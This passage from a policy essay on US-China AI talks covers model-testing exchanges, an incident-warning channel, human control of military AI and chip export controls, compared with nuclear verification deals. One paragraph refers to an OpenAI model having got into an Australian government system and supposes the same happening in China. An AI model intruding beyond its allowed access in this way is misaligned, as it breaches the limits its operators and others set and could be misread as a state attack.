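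On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes found no mention of this in China's public summary. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the next round was set for 27 November.

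Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The agreement he described goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance.

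The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it is unfinished. Public statements do not specify who staffs it, what kind of incident should trigger a warning, or what happens afterwards. If OpenAI's model had got into a Chinese government system in June instead of an Australian one, Chinese engineers would have seen an intrusion from an American company, and Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could misread a technical event as an attack because the two have no shared criteria. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

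All this resembles the Argentine-Brazilian agreement of 1980, which provided for exchanges of information but no inspections. Argentina and Brazil took another decade to accept inspectors, although they had already settled their main quarrel and had little fear of each other's programmes. The United States and China are in the kind of race that Argentina and Brazil avoided. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead.

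The chip dispute may have to be settled, or at least shelved, before inspections are possible, as the Itaipu dispute was between Argentina and Brazil. The AI dialogue does not seem to be settling it. BIS published its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's own department helped to draft it. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Running the AI dialogue through the trade talks also exposes it to every other trade dispute. China broke off nuclear arms control talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and it could break off the AI dialogue in the same way.

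American chips are a poor reward for China, so the sample bargain offers mainly reciprocal restraint. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips. Trump suggested in a Fox News interview that Nvidia might sell China its stronger Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are out of date (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). If Beijing believes him, it can wait for them without conceding anything. It probably values an end to new controls more, and the United States can grant that in small steps and withdraw it.

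Small, reversible steps also avoid Ukraine's mistake of handing over everything first. The two laboratories with the most to lose could start by running the same test on their own models and exchanging the method. They would exchange results only if both trusted the method, and visits would come last. Each side would also keep something to withhold. China, for example, can again restrict minerals that Western factories need.

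Whatever the order of steps in the bargain, a government that thinks the winner takes everything will accept tests that slow both sides equally and cheat on any that slow it more than its rival. Without a way to find secret projects, the tests would mainly cover models that developers already planned to release. They would still be useful, because accidents and criminal misuse, which neither government wants, often begin with released models, but they would not restrain a military programme.

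### Keeping some denial

Hardly any of these proposals would end export controls. The penalty in O'Keefe's bargain is exclusion from chips, so it depends on the power to refuse them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track chips much as they track enriched uranium, to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states. CNAS recommends stronger enforcement alongside its offer of AI applications. Carnegie warned that largely removing controls on countries other than China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue, but also that too much control would cut American companies off from major markets.

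The nuclear record supports defenders of chip denial on one point. Park responded to threats and offers only once he stopped expecting the French plant to arrive. An offer of chips is likewise worth more to a government that cannot buy them elsewhere. Denial also allows time for research on monitoring, which needs some years.

American export controls pushed Sweden towards reactors suited to making a bomb, and chip controls have given Beijing a reason to build an industry that Washington will not be able to switch off. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind with its own chips. If he is right, the United States has those years to trade some of its chip controls for inspections, but its bargaining position will weaken each year it waits.
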